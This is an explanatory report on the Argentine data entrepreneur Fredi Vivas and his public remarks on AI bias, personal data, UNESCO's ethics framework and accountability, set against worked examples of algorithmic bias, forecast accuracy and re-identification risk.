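# Fredi Vivas on AI ethics, bias, personal data and responsible use

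## Who is Fredi Vivas, and where has he spoken about AI ethics?

Fredi Vivas is an Argentine systems engineer, co-founder and chief executive of the data company RockingData, and author of popular books in Spanish on artificial intelligence (AI). He also teaches at the University of San Andrés and often speaks at business and public events. His known remarks on the ethics of AI come mostly from short press interviews between about 2022 and 2026. Only one of these, from 2023, has more than a few sentences on the subject.

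### From journalism to data consulting

Vivas came to engineering late. He finished a journalism degree at the University of Lomas de Zamora in 2002, wrote technical material for an online-learning platform, and then edited a Microsoft portal for Latin America. In 2007 he joined the phone company Telefónica de Argentina as a computer trainer and began studying engineering while working there. He graduated in 2013, and by 2015 he was running big-data projects at Telefónica. These details come from El Cronista's *Estos argentinos convierten los datos que nadie usan en millones de pesos* (roughly, "these Argentines turn data nobody uses into millions of pesos"). The profile is dated August 2017 but must be from 2018, since it describes his company's launch in late 2017 as a past event. El Cronista lists his engineering degree as being from the National Technological University. Coursalytics'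 *Fredi Vivas*, an entry in a directory of executive courses, lists an engineering degree from the Universidad Abierta Interamericana and a master's from the National Technological University.

In 2017 Vivas won a Buenos Aires city government contest for a place on the three-month Global Solutions Program at Singularity University, a Silicon Valley training organisation backed by Google and NASA. There he won an internal contest with 42.city, which he described as a marketplace of civic technologies, and stayed three more months. This is probably more fairly described as six months on an innovation programme, although publicity for his talks tends to call it postgraduate study alongside the world's most renowned scientists, and El Doce, a television channel in Córdoba, called the place the University of Google and NASA.

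Back home he founded RockingData with two friends from Telefónica, the telecommunications engineer Diego Oyola and the business administrator Martín Maffioli. The three also played in a band, hence the name. They invested US$300,000 of their own money. In 2018 the firm was made up of the founders and six rotating freelancers, and it expected to bill 2 million pesos that year. An undated El Cronista profile, from about 2022, reported that the firm had 50 employees, all but one in Argentina, and still no outside capital. El Doce reported around the same time that turnover had tripled the year before and passed US$1 million.

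RockingData's customers are mainly large organisations. Early ones included the brewer AB InBev and Argentina's national register of poor neighbourhoods, a state body. Noticias del 6 (2023) added the online marketplace MercadoLibre and the oil company YPF, and El Doce mentioned that RockingData helped AstraZeneca build up its data engineering. Much of this work concerns people. Vivas told El Doce, "We create algorithms for companies so that they understand their customers", and said the purpose was to know what to offer those customers or what to improve.

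In April 2026 El Cronista reported a partnership between RockingData and Grupo ST, which includes the life insurer Life Seguros. Life Seguros has 9.7 million individual clients and already automates part of its claims handling. Software reads the documents, a model estimates the chance of fraud, and a set of rules determines whether the claim is paid or passed to an analyst. Questions about bias and accountability have practical consequences for a client like this. El Cronista credited RockingData with helping to speed up the group's wider data strategy, but not with the claims system.

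Vivas has wanted for years to sell to smaller businesses too. In 2018 he hoped to do less consulting and sell a product, and in 2021 RockingData launched a data-science platform for small and medium-sized firms. "My business is for everyone to have access to data science," he told El Cronista, "not only 15 companies." By the time of the 2022 profile, only seven customers were using the platform "in learning mode", reporting their experience and suggesting simplifications. The same profile described his clients as mainly large Argentine companies.

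Much of his other work is in teaching. According to Coursalytics, he taught at the University of Palermo in 2018 and 2019, led the Buenos Aires chapter of Singularity University from 2018, and has coordinated the big-data programme at San Andrés since 2019.

### What a data company does

In September 2023, Vivas gave a slide talk, *Humanos en la era de la inteligencia artificial*, for the Argentine farmers' network CREA. He described data work as a sequence of four questions: what happened, why did it happen, what will happen, and what action to take. He put the first two under "analytics", which concerns the past, and the third under "data science", which concerns the future. Data engineers prepare the data so that others can use it, data analysts turn it into recommendations, often using only Excel and statistics, and data scientists build the predictive models.

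Suppose a bank wants to lose less money on bad loans. (The example is invented, though banking was among RockingData's first sectors.) An analyst counts the loans that customers failed to repay last year, then looks for what those customers had in common, such as low income or a short time in their job. A data scientist uses several years of old loans, each marked as repaid or not, to build a model that gives every new applicant a probability of default. Someone at the bank then has to act on that number, perhaps by refusing everyone above 10 percent, charging them more interest, or sending their files to a loan officer. Vivas told El Cronista in about 2022 that the exercise makes no sense without a concrete action at the end.

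The third step usually relies on *machine learning*, which means building a program by having it find patterns in data instead of writing each rule by hand. For example, the program might work out from the bank's old loans that a short employment history adds two points of risk. Those loans are the *training data*, the examples in which the system finds its patterns.

Training data also accounts for much of the cost, at least for large systems, Vivas said in a 2023 public interview published in SDGs Universities' *Fredi Vivas & the Fascination with Understanding How Machines “Think”*. He said anyone can build an AI at home with the free programming language Python, but training it on data is expensive and complex. His own researchers had told him they could have made something like the model behind ChatGPT, but the question was how much it would have cost them.

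Most AI ethics terms apply to some step in the bank's sequence. The loan files are *personal data*, meaning information about an identified or identifiable person. The bank might instead give its consultants *anonymised data*, which is data altered so that the people in it should no longer be identifiable. If the finished model wrongly marks down applicants from one neighbourhood more often than those from others, it shows *algorithmic bias*, which is systematic error or disadvantage that an automated system causes for some groups more than others.

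Two further terms describe what the bank owes the people it scores. *Transparency* means letting affected people and inspectors know that the bank uses such a system, what data it uses and how it reaches its results. *Accountability* means that an identifiable person or organisation has to explain the system's decisions and answer for any harm they cause. *Responsible AI* is the usual name in business and government for building and using AI with attention to bias, privacy, transparency and accountability.

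### The books

Editorial Galerna published Vivas's first book, *¿Cómo piensan las máquinas?* ("How do machines think?"), in September 2021, according to Noticias del 6. Its subtitle is "artificial intelligence for humans", and its cover shows a robot in the pose of Rodin's *Thinker*. In the blurb, the publisher says that an AI wrote part of the text, gives flu forecasts for hospitals and card fraud detection as examples of what the technology can do, and asks what its limits and risks are. This marketing copy shows that Vivas and Galerna thought the risks worth advertising in 2021, before ChatGPT, but it doesn't show how Vivas answers those questions.

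In the 2023 interview, Vivas recalled a forecast from the book that AI would stop being a separate concept and become part of everything else. He also answered the title's question, saying that machines neither think nor learn, and that people use such words to simplify. He said machines simulate a type of intelligence. He added that AI does not feel emotions or have anything like consciousness, though he granted that nobody quite knows what consciousness is.

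His second book, *Invisible*, is listed among his credits in *Ciclo Intensivo de IA*, an August 2024 Evenpro brochure for a company workshop, and El Cronista mentioned it in April 2026. Both sources give only the title, so the book can't be cited here as evidence of his views on bias or privacy.

Vivas's third book, *Generación IA*, is forthcoming or already out. The bookseller Casa del Libro had it on a pre-order list by March 2026. The blurb mentions scientists who discover proteins, artists who create with AI and teachers who work with intelligent assistants. It describes the book's view as "ethical, human and realistic" and encourages readers to stop fearing the technology and treat it as an ally. It is unclear how much of the book deals with ethics.

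### The record on ethics

Vivas's biographies say he has given TEDx talks and contributed to Clarín, Infobae, La Nación, Perfil and other outlets, but they don't identify any particular piece. A smaller set of his contributions can be dated and checked, and in two cases someone else covered the ethics part of the programme.

The first is from 2021, when Vivas gave the closing talk at a La Nación event on data in business. The talk had the same title as his book. La Nación's *Agenda SmartData* also lists a session on bias, AI and gender, but the speaker was Cecilia Danesi, a specialist in AI, gender and law. *Smart data*, La Nación's October 2021 report on what appears to be the same event, quotes neither Vivas nor Danesi, though it asserts in passing that data "eliminate biases".

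The second case is the 2024 workshop, which Vivas offered with Augusto Salvatto, an innovation consultant who coordinates courses with him at San Andrés. Vivas was to teach the foundations of AI, data strategy and a practical data project, while Salvatto was to teach the block on generative AI and its "ethical challenges". Two programmes are too few to establish a habit, and a sensible division of labour could explain both, but neither counts as a statement by Vivas on ethics.

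His most recent press coverage is about business. Los Andes, a newspaper in Mendoza, ran four articles around his appearance at the Pilares IA event there in June 2026. Laciar's *La inteligencia artificial dejó de ser futuro* took its headline from his remark that AI had stopped being the future. A week later, Laciar's *Fredi Vivas, a fondo* quoted him as saying that AI had become "a business decision". Laciar's *Fredi Vivas en Ciclo Pilares* then reported him calling Mendoza the kind of environment where AI has real and measurable impact. After the event, Chiani's *Fredi Vivas en Ciclo Pilares* led with his warning that AI is a tool but not a differentiator, presumably meaning that having it won't set a company apart. Editors choose headlines, so these are weak evidence about what he left out.

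| Date | Source | Bearing on ethics |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Profile, El Cronista | None |
| October 2021 | Closing talk at a La Nación event | No words of his on record; Danesi spoke on bias |
| About 2022 | Profile, El Cronista | Mixed-discipline staff, anonymous hospital data, people as the ones who act |
| About 2022 | Television interview, El Doce | None |
| 2023 | Public interview, SDGs Universities | Bias, a UNESCO framework, lawmakers' understanding of technology, compulsory training |
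| June 2023 | Talk in Posadas, Noticias del 6 | Advance notice promises limits, risks and responsible use |
| September 2023 | Farmers' talk, Vivas | None in the text of the slides |
| August 2024 | Workshop brochure, Evenpro | Salvatto's block, not his |
| April 2026 | Comments, El Cronista | Superficial use of AI can breed distrust |
| June 2026 | Four Los Andes articles, Laciar and Chiani | None in the headlines or summaries |

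The 2023 interview is therefore the main source. Vivas gave it some months after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, before an audience at Ticmas, an Argentine education company, as part of a series organised with his own university, San Andrés. Much of it is about how ChatGPT works, who paid for it and whether Google could catch up. Ethics comes up when the interviewer asks how dangerous AI is, and again when they discuss Elon Musk's new AI company. Even here, Vivas was responding to prompts on stage rather than presenting a prepared position.

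In the SDGs Universities version, the middle of the conversation is in Spanish, while the opening and the end read like machine translation into English. Even the Spanish becomes nonsensical for a line or two in Vivas's answer about the open letter that called for a pause in developing giant language models. The general meaning of his answers is clear enough, but an argument that depends on his exact wording would be risky.

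The slides for the farmers, from the same year, contrast oddly with it. Vivas opened by comparing human art with machine art, including a painting by Ivan Kramskoi and a poem by Rafael Cadenas, and covered the field's history from the first use of the word "robot" in 1920 to ChatGPT. He then turned to farming, with a model that recognised 12 diseases and pests in images with 92.39 percent accuracy, and cameras and drones that count animals and flag unusual behaviour. He wrote nothing about risks on the slides, though he may well have talked about them. Perhaps there is less reason to raise them when a system is used to detect blight on a leaf than when it is used to score a borrower.

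El Cronista quoted Vivas in an April 2026 article on why Argentine companies struggle to get past pilot projects. He argued that AI "is not a technical discipline, but a business one", and that a company should begin by asking which business problem it wants to solve, not which model is the most advanced. The article also cites a national survey by Di Tella University and the research organisation Fundar in which 27 percent mentioned ethics and privacy concerns as a barrier to using AI, but Vivas did not comment on that figure.

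## How does he think bias in AI systems should be reduced?

In his 2023 interview, Vivas suggested reducing bias by including people from outside engineering in AI projects and by working from a shared ethical framework, and he pointed to UNESCO's. He did not go into much detail on either suggestion.

When an interviewer complained about American senators who had wanted "nerds" to explain Facebook to them, Vivas answered, in the version SDGs Universities published, that RockingData has philosophers who think about how to reduce the biases of AI, and that it also needs people who know about law, politics and psychology. He had told El Cronista much the same in about 2022, but then he listed social science, politics, philosophy, psychology and statistics, and said the purpose was to put data in context, without mentioning bias. He did not say in either interview how many such colleagues he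 had, or describe a project that one of them had changed, so it is hard to know how much they matter inside the company.

### How bias gets into a system

Whether either idea would work depends on where the bias comes from. Enzo Ferrante (2021), in *Inteligencia artificial y sesgos algorítmicos*, traced it to the data, the model and the people who build the system. Ferrante, an Argentine systems engineer like Vivas, develops machine-learning methods for medical images at Conicet, the national research council.

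In his simplest example, all the dogs in a set of training photos are black and all the cats are white. Colour separates the two perfectly, so a system trained on these photos will rely on it and will almost certainly label a white dog as a cat. The mistake happens because the photos included no white dogs, not because anyone wrote a rule against them.

The same thing happens with people. Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that face-detection software could not detect her face until she put on a white mask. She and Timnit Gebru later showed that several commercial systems did worst on dark-skinned women. Ferrante thought this might be because the training photos included too few of them. More than 45 percent of the images in ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures used to train many popular image classifiers, came from the United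 States. Systems trained on it recognise a Western bride in white as a bride, but label an Indian bride in traditional dress as "costume" or "performance art".

Data that represent everyone can also produce bias, because they reflect existing inequalities. Ferrante cited a credit-card company that gave a woman a limit of almost half her husband's, although their incomes, spending and debts were similar. He suspected that the model had learned the general pay gap between men and women from its training data. Adding more women's records would not fix this, because those records would show the same lower pay.

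The model can then amplify a skew in the data. Google Translate, for example, tended to translate the English "nurse" as the feminine *enfermera* and "doctor" as masculine. If, to use an invented figure, the training texts use the feminine for "nurse" 90 percent of the time, a system built to minimize errors does best by always choosing the feminine, which is right 90 percent of the time. Choosing it at random 90 percent of the time would be right only 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The system would therefore make every nurse female, although the texts do so only 90 percent of the time.

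Ferrante warned that hiding gender or ethnicity from a model may not be enough to remedy bias, because other variables still correlate with the hidden one and these models are good at finding correlations. For example, if a bank deleted ethnicity from its loan files, the model might still infer much of it from applicants' addresses.

Ferrante noted that many of the formal definitions of fairness are incompatible, so somebody has to choose between them. The bank example shows why, again with invented figures. Of 100 applicants from the north of a city, 90 would repay a loan, and of 100 from the south, 70 would. A model that made no mistakes would have the same error rate on both sides, but it would approve 90 northerners and only 70 southerners. To approve 80 from each side instead, the bank would have to refuse 10 northerners who would have repaid and lend to 10 southerners who wouldn't.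 Each side would then have 10 mistakes, but of opposite kinds. As long as the two sides repay at different rates, no model that can tell good borrowers from bad ones can give both sides equal approvals and also equal rates of each kind of mistake.

The people who develop a system decide whom to sample, what to measure and how to judge the result. Ferrante argued that a team with too narrow a range of views will very probably not even notice a bias, let alone correct it. He acknowledged that he had not considered that his own models might be sexist or racist until a colleague recommended an article about such AI.

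### What a mixed team could change

Vivas's staffing proposal most directly affects the people and, through them, their choices about data and models. It is probably most useful for choosing between definitions of fairness. Engineers don't learn in their degrees whether the bank should equalise approvals or errors, but a philosopher can at least set out what each choice assumes, and a lawyer may know that the law has already settled part of the question.

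It helps less with the data. A sociologist might point out that the loan files contain hardly anyone who works informally, but someone still has to find those people, record whether they repaid, and pay for the work. Discussion also won't reveal that a model has reconstructed ethnicity from addresses, so someone has to test the model for that.

Another difficulty is that Vivas and Ferrante mean different things by a varied team. Vivas listed academic disciplines, while Ferrante listed gender, social class, ethnicity, beliefs, age and sexual orientation. Ferrante also cited a 2019 report by the AI Now Institute, a research group then at New York University, in which women made up 15 percent of AI research staff at Facebook and 10 percent at Google. A company could hire philosophers, lawyers and psychologists who all grew up in the same few neighbourhoods of Buenos Aires. Buolamwini was a computer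 scientist, so she would not have added a new discipline to an engineering team, but she found the fault because the software failed on her own face. Vivas may well care about this sort of diversity, but he did not mention it in either interview.

His advice is conventional, which counts somewhat in its favour. Secretaría de Innovación Pública's *Recomendaciones para una Inteligencia Artificial Fiable*, the Argentine government's guide for public-sector projects, came out in June 2023 and lists forming "a diverse and multidisciplinary" team as the first step before a project begins. The guide goes much further than Vivas did. It recommends considering whether the problem needs AI at all and how people will control the system. It also recommends a premortem, an exercise in which a team imagines that its project has failed and works out why. Later steps cover validating the data and the model,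 recording those checks, making the system auditable and monitoring it in use.

### The voice-payment app

As an example of possible bias, Vivas asked whether an app that transfers money by voice would understand a user who is dyslexic or elderly.

Dyslexia is an odd choice, because it mainly affects reading and spelling. A dyslexic customer might find a voice app easier than one that requires typing. A speech impairment, such as a stammer or slurred speech after a stroke, fits the example much better. Vivas may have used the wrong word, or the transcript may be wrong (Spanish has a similar term, *dislalia*, for difficulty pronouncing sounds). A speech therapist on the team would have caught the mistake, which slightly supports his proposal.

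A calculation with invented figures shows why the question is a good one. The app has 10,000 users, and 9,000 of them speak in a way that is typical of the recordings in its training data. The other 1,000 are elderly or have a speech impairment.

| Users | Number | Share understood | Understood | Not understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical speakers | 9,000 | 98% | 8,820 | 180 |
| Elderly or speech-impaired | 1,000 | 68% | 680 | 320 |
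| All | 10,000 | 95% | 9,500 | 500 |

The developer reports 95 percent accuracy, but the app fails for nearly one in three people in the smaller group and only one in fifty of the rest. The smaller group makes up a tenth of the users and accounts for 64 percent of the failures.

Improving the average may not help them either. If engineers raise accuracy for typical speakers by one point, to 99 percent, the app understands 90 more people. To get the same gain from the smaller group, they would have to raise its accuracy by nine points. A team that has to show better overall accuracy by the end of the quarter will probably work on the typical speakers, and the gap will widen.

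The 68 percent is itself an average. The app might understand 800 elderly users 80 percent of the time and 200 speech-impaired users 20 percent of the time. This is one reason Ferrante wanted audits to cover combinations of characteristics as well as single ones.

A psychologist or an older colleague may well think of these users before the launch, but the developer still has to test each group separately, with enough people in it, to find out whether the app understands them 68 percent of the time or 94 percent. If a trial has 100 participants in the same proportions as the users, only ten come from the smaller group. With a true rate of 68 percent, the app would still understand nine or all ten of them in about one trial in eight, and the developer would miss the problem. The developer therefore needs to recruit far more of these speakers than their share of customers, and to ask people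 about their age and health in order to identify them.

### What UNESCO's framework is

Vivas used the payment app to explain why a shared framework matters. He said that before UNESCO's framework, anyone starting an AI project had to imagine for themselves which issues needed attention. He said little had been written on the subject, and that "the only thing there is" was the framework, which UNESCO had made a year earlier from a two-year study of good practice in 150 countries.

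Parts of this are right. The text is UNESCO's *Recomendación sobre la ética de la inteligencia artificial*, published in 2022. Its General Conference ordered a draft in November 2019 and adopted the result in November 2021, which accounts for the two years. It is unclear where the figure of 150 countries comes from, since UNESCO had 193 member states at the time. The document sets out values and principles and recommends policies to governments in eleven areas, starting with ethical impact assessment, so it is not a study of good practice.

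UNESCO's framework was certainly not the only one. Its preamble mentions "numerous" national policies and frameworks from UN bodies, regional organisations, companies, professional associations and scientists. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries, had adopted a recommendation on AI in 2019. Argentina signed up to it, and the library of the Argentine Congress, Biblioteca del Congreso de la Nación (2025), lists it under the country's legal framework for AI. An expert group appointed by the European Commission also published ethics guidelines in 2019. Vivas was speaking off the cuff, and perhaps he meant that only UNESCO's framework had worldwide backing, which would be much easier to defend. But a developer who took him literally would miss a lot of useful material.

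He also called the framework a *tratado*, which in Spanish can mean a treaty or a treatise. If he meant a treaty, he was wrong, because a treaty binds the states that ratify it. UNESCO recommends that its members apply these provisions "on a voluntary basis", through whatever laws or other measures their constitutions allow. RockingData could ignore the framework without breaking the law, unless Argentina had written the same duty into its own legislation.

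According to the preamble, AI can absorb existing biases and make them worse, leading to discrimination and exclusion. Under the principle on fairness and non-discrimination, those who build and use AI should make all reasonable efforts to avoid biased results throughout a system's life, and people harmed by a biased decision should have a remedy. The text includes companies, programmers and data specialists among those responsible, and it covers the ethics of every stage, from research and financing to monitoring and shutting the system down.

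So the framework could prompt questions at each point where Ferrante sees bias getting in. It would remind the app's developer to think about users missing from the training data, even if nobody on the team is old or has a stammer, which is a real advantage over relying on the team's own experience. But it has no rule that 68 percent is too low or that a 30-point gap between groups should stop a launch, and it doesn't specify whether the bank should aim for equal approvals or equal errors. Someone still has to turn "all reasonable efforts" into a test with a numerical threshold.

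### Evidence that either proposal works

Calls for diverse teams and bias audits are common, but evidence of how well these measures work is scarcer. Searches for work from 2025 and 2026 found no study that compared the measured bias of systems built by mixed teams and by engineers alone, or that measured a system's bias before and after an audit. The proposals may still work. Ferrante's argument gives a decent reason to expect mixed teams to help, since people have to notice a problem before they can fix it, but how much they help is unknown. An audit can reduce bias only if someone acts on the result.

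Searches found no published bias tests from RockingData, though it may run them privately, as client contracts often forbid disclosure. In about 2022, El Cronista reported an overall accuracy of 98 percent for a RockingData model that forecast a clinic's COVID cases 15 days ahead. An overall figure is reasonable there because the clinic wanted to know how many patients would come and was not making decisions about individual patients. Vivas said of that project in 2023 that, perfect or not, it was much better than having no idea what might happen. That standard is sensible for planning hospital shifts but poor for the payment app, where a good average doesn't help the customer who can't pay.

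The insurer Life Seguros, whose parent group is a RockingData partner, reports its results in the same way. In April 2026 El Cronista wrote that the insurer's automated system was settling 30 percent of claims, twice what the company had expected, with faster processing, happier customers and better fraud detection. The article doesn't break down the results by age or region, so a reader can't tell whether the fraud model wrongly flags honest claimants in some groups more often than in others. RockingData may not have worked on that system, but its philosophers would be useful on a system of that kind.

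In *Los tres desafíos que enfrentan las empresas a la hora de adoptar*, a short undated piece in El Cronista, Vivas named skills, integration with old software, and "security and trust" as the obstacles companies face with AI. By trust he meant whether companies can rely on the results AI gives them. He did not mention bias, or whether the people those results describe can rely on them too.

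## What does he say about personal data, transparency and responsibility for decisions?

In the interviews and slides found for this report, Vivas says very little about personal data and nothing about what a company should tell the people its models assess. He is clearer about responsibility, saying that a model predicts and people then have to decide what to do. His best example of both is a hospital project from the pandemic.

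### The COVID forecast

Vivas told El Cronista in about 2022 that RockingData had worked during Argentina's COVID lockdown with a private hospital that had received the second-highest number of cases in the country. His team used anonymous data from the emergency room, along with the cases already admitted, to build a model that forecast the number of incoming COVID patients 15 days ahead. El Cronista put the model's accuracy at 98 percent. The hospital used the forecasts to make decisions about wards, emergency shifts, staff leave and supplies.

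El Cronista did not name the hospital, but it was probably the Sanatorio Güemes in Buenos Aires. In the 2023 interview published by SDGs Universities, Vivas said that he and Diego Pereyra, who wrote a book on the future of health, had built a model to predict COVID cases at "the Güemes clinic" a couple of years before. The task and dates match, but no source found confirms that the projects are the same, and RockingData could have done similar work for two hospitals.

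Vivas added that the project could just as well have been about dengue or any other disease. The same method might work for dengue, but the model would need new data, because mosquitoes spread the disease and its season depends on the weather.

### What the 98 percent leaves out

Forecasts of patient numbers are rarely exactly right, so "98 percent accurate" needs a definition, which El Cronista didn't give. A hypothetical week shows how much the figure depends on that definition.

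| Day | Forecast | Actual admissions | Miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 35 | 20 | 15 |
| Tuesday | 35 | 25 | 10 |
| Wednesday | 35 | 30 | 5 |
| Thursday | 35 | 35 | 0 |
| Friday | 35 | 40 | 5 |
| Saturday | 35 | 50 | 15 |
| Sunday | 35 | 50 | 15 |
| Week | 245 | 250 | 65 |

The forecast for the whole week is five patients short, which makes it 98 percent accurate. The daily misses add up to 65 patients, or 26 percent of the total, so the same forecast is 74 percent accurate day by day. It would be good enough for ordering masks, but a manager who used it to draw up the rota would have too many nurses on Monday and too few at the weekend, and would miss that admissions were climbing.

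Real models differ in this way too. In a thesis on children's hospital admissions for respiratory infections in Chile, Frohlich (2026) compared a machine-learning model with a classic epidemic model, which divides the population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. The epidemic model gave better early warning, predicting a peak on 2 June when the actual peak came on 5 June. The machine-learning model better predicted the peak's size and shape. Which model was more accurate depends on whether the hospital most needs to know when its beds will fill or how many it will need.

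The days the developer used for the test also matter, because a model can fit the months it learned from almost perfectly and then fail on the next wave. *A Machine Learning Approach for Prediction of Hospital Bed Availability*, a thesis on predicting hospital discharges, is more informative on this point. Its tool gives three predictions with different levels of uncertainty. According to the thesis, the confidence levels come from a simulation on past data that compared the tool's forecasts with what then happened. This gives a manager some idea of how many spare beds to keep.

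RockingData was one of many in this respect. Forecasters used epidemic models widely during the pandemic but did little to evaluate them, according to *Evaluación cuantitativa de un modelo SEIR para predecir casos de COVID-19* (Pereyra Irujo, Velázquez and Perinetti, 2023). The paper retrospectively tested one such model's forecasts at one to three weeks ahead.

Vivas defended the forecast as better than having no idea, but the hospital already knew how many patients had come in the week before. The forecast should be compared with a simple rule, such as assuming that the next fortnight will look like the last one. This rule may be very accurate when cases are steady, and a model is worth paying for only if it does better, especially when cases start to rise or fall. RockingData's model may have done so, but a single percentage in a newspaper isn't enough to tell.

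### How much personal data a forecast needs

Forecasting totals takes very little personal data. The hospital could count its own patients and give the consultants one line per day with the date, the number of people who came to the emergency room with a fever or cough, and the number admitted. A year of data would be 365 lines, with no individual patient records. Very small counts can still identify someone, for example if the hospital splits the figures by age and reports one admission over 95, but that is easy to avoid.

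Vivas did not explain whether RockingData received daily counts or a record for each visit with the names removed. Calling the data "anonymous" would need much stronger support in the second case.

Suppose a hospital has records of 20,000 emergency visits, each by a different person, and deletes the names and identity numbers but leaves age, sex and home district. (The figures are invented, though Buenos Aires does have 48 neighbourhoods.) With 90 ages, 2 sexes and 48 districts, the records have 8,640 possible combinations, an average of 2.3 visits each. If patients fell into these combinations purely by chance, about one in ten, or roughly 2,000 people, would be the only one in theirs. Real patients are less evenly spread. Thirty-year-olds who live near the hospital share their combination with others, but a man of 88 from the far side of the city is probably the only one in his.

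A forecasting model also needs dates, which make patients much easier to identify. If the visits took place over 100 days and each record includes the date, there are 864,000 possible combinations, and more than 97 percent of the patients have a unique one. Anyone who knows that their 61-year-old neighbour went to that emergency room on a particular Tuesday can probably find the record and read the diagnosis.

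A privacy specialist interviewed on the podcast Intangiblia said organisations often mistakenly believe that removing some identifying details is enough, when others can combine the remaining data with other databases.

The hospital can reduce the risk by making the records less detailed. Using 9 age bands, 2 sexes, 6 zones and 14 weeks gives only 1,512 combinations, with an average of 13 visits in each. This removes the daily pattern, but the hospital can supply daily totals separately.

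The Argentine lawyer Johanna Faliero set a stricter standard in *Limitar la dependencia algorítmica* (2021). She argued for a human right to anonymity, which would include making anonymisation irreversible and, where possible, preventing anyone from collecting the data at all. A hospital that replaces each name with a code but keeps the list of codes would not meet this standard, because it could reverse the process. Faliero also thought that AI inherently conflicts with the principle of collecting only the data a task requires, since developers improve their models by gathering more data, which also increases the risks.

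The COVID forecast is only a partial answer to her, because daily counts would have been enough for it, which made it an unusually easy case. Vivas has described RockingData's business as the kind of work that tells a company what to offer each of its customers. That work requires records that can be traced to individuals, or at least to small groups, rather than totals. In the sources found, Vivas mentions anonymous data only in connection with the hospital, so it is unclear what safeguards he favours for customer data.

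Argentina's general law on personal data is Law 25.326, which Congress passed in 2000. It covers information about people who are identified or can be identified, so a file without names may still fall under it. It allows organisations to share health data without consent for epidemiological studies if they protect patients' identities by "dissociation", the law's term for breaking the link between the data and the person. Deleting the names in the example above would probably not achieve that. Searches found no official page showing how the law stands in late 2026, and Congress may have amended these provisions.

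### Who decides after the prediction

Vivas told El Cronista in about 2022 that building a predictive model is only one part of a process, with steps before and after it, and that afterwards a person makes a decision. "There we separate ourselves 100% from the technology," he said. In his view, the decision belongs purely to the client organisation, whose people have to make acting on predictions part of their daily routine.

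This describes the hospital well. The model produces a number, and somebody cancels leave or orders more masks. If the rota turns out badly, the hospital can find out who approved it.

It is true that "people decide", but some of those people work for the consultant and make part of the decision when they build the model, often before the client has seen anything. Developers commonly train a forecasting model to keep its average error small, and many of the usual measures count ten patients too many the same as ten too few. In a hospital, predicting too many leaves nurses idle, while predicting too few leaves sick people on trolleys. Most managers would rather have a forecast that errs on the high side, but they will get one only if somebody asks which error is worse before the developers start.

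Vivas said in 2023 that machines only simulate intelligence. He didn't conclude in the interview that a person or company, rather than the machine, must answer for a mistake, though that would follow easily from his claim.

### When the system pays by itself

His account is harder to apply to the claims system at Life Seguros (which may not be RockingData's work). When a claim passes the fraud model and the policy rules, the system pays it without a human decision. In April 2026 Paola Feller, the parent group's director of digital transformation and AI, told El Cronista that 30 percent of claims were already settled this way and that the share was still growing.

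People still made the decisions, but earlier, when they wrote the rules. Each of those decisions applies to thousands of claims, so a mistake in one can affect them all. The insurer's analysts monitor the system's decisions continuously on dashboards, which is a sensible precaution. According to El Cronista, this has also drawn the company's attention to variables it used to overlook.

The system also seems to automate only approvals. According to El Cronista, it can pay claims by itself but passes complex cases to an analyst instead of refusing them. This is a sensible design for a life insurer, because a wrong refusal may leave a widow unable to pay her rent, which is worse than the company losing some money on a wrong payment.

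So the claimants with the most to lose do get a human decision, as Vivas would want. How much that protects them depends on how the analyst treats the fraud score. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 claims are fraudulent, and that the model catches 90 percent of these but also flags 5 percent of honest claims. (These figures are invented because the article doesn't give the insurer's own.) The model will flag 18 fraudulent claims and 49 honest ones, so nearly three-quarters of the people it flags are honest. An analyst who knows this will treat a flag as a reason to read the file. One who doesn't, or who is short of time, may treat the flag as proof of fraud, in which case the human review adds little.

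In the sources found, Vivas does not say whether the analyst, the insurer or the firm that built the model should be responsible for the harm in such a case. He leaves the decision to the client, which would suggest that the client is responsible. But he was explaining to a business newspaper how a data project works, so it would be unfair to read a theory of liability into his comments.

### Lawmakers, training and the pause letter

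In the 2023 interview, Vivas said that training should be compulsory for legislators and for society in general. He brought up Cambridge Analytica, the British political consultancy that obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, mostly without their knowledge. He said you could tell that American legislators didn't understand what they were asking when they questioned Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, in 2018. The interviewer said that the same had happened with TikTok, and Vivas replied that it would keep happening.

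He drew this lesson from one of the best-known abuses of personal data. Most of the Facebook users involved had never agreed to give the consultancy their data, but he didn't discuss consent or how much an app should be able to collect, perhaps because he was answering a question about how dangerous AI is.

The proposal is only a sentence or two long. Vivas did not say who would teach the courses, what they would cover, or what would happen to citizens who declined to attend. The case for teaching legislators is fairly good, since they can demand documents and summon executives, and would get more useful answers if they asked better questions. Everyone else would benefit less. A good course on machine learning would teach an insurance claimant how a fraud model might have flagged her, but she still wouldn't know whether one did, or why, unless the insurer told her.

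The interviewer had also asked about the open letter of March 2023, in which Elon Musk and many AI researchers called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. Vivas thought the letter could be either a call for caution, because nobody yet understood what giant language models would do to society, jobs and legislation, or a competitor's move, because Musk was starting an AI company and would benefit if everyone else paused. He did not choose between these readings. Later he said that Musk could hardly want to stop AI altogether, since Tesla's cars use it, and that Musk's new company was meant to develop AI ethically and responsibly.

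It was reasonable to wonder about Musk's motives, but we can't tell from them whether a pause was a good idea. Other signatories, such as the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, had no rival chatbot to launch. Vivas doesn't seem to have said whether he would have supported a pause.

### Trust in 2026

Vivas called trust in AI's results "the term of the year" in the short El Cronista piece on the obstacles companies face, which was online by mid-April 2026. He paired trust with security, which could include personal data, but the piece has nothing more from him on security.

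In El Cronista's longer April article, Vivas said that most people in all Argentine companies use AI, "whether they admit it or not", well or badly, and with or without tools the company has chosen. He warned that superficial use combined with inflated expectations could lead to disappointment and to distrust of what AI and serious data work can really do.

The Di Tella and Fundar survey in the same article doesn't fit his claim very well. Only 27.5 percent of workers surveyed in August and September 2025 said they used AI for work. For a majority to be using it, about three in ten of the others would have had to be hiding it or unaware of it. The mismatch could be because the survey covered workers in general, while Vivas probably meant the office staff of the companies he deals with. Use may also have risen in the seven months between the survey and the article. His claim is plausible for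 a bank's head office, but not for the whole Argentine workforce in 2025.

His point about superficial use was better supported. In the survey, 71 percent of respondents used AI only to look up information, 85.6 percent had taught themselves, and just 16 percent said their organisation had an official strategy.

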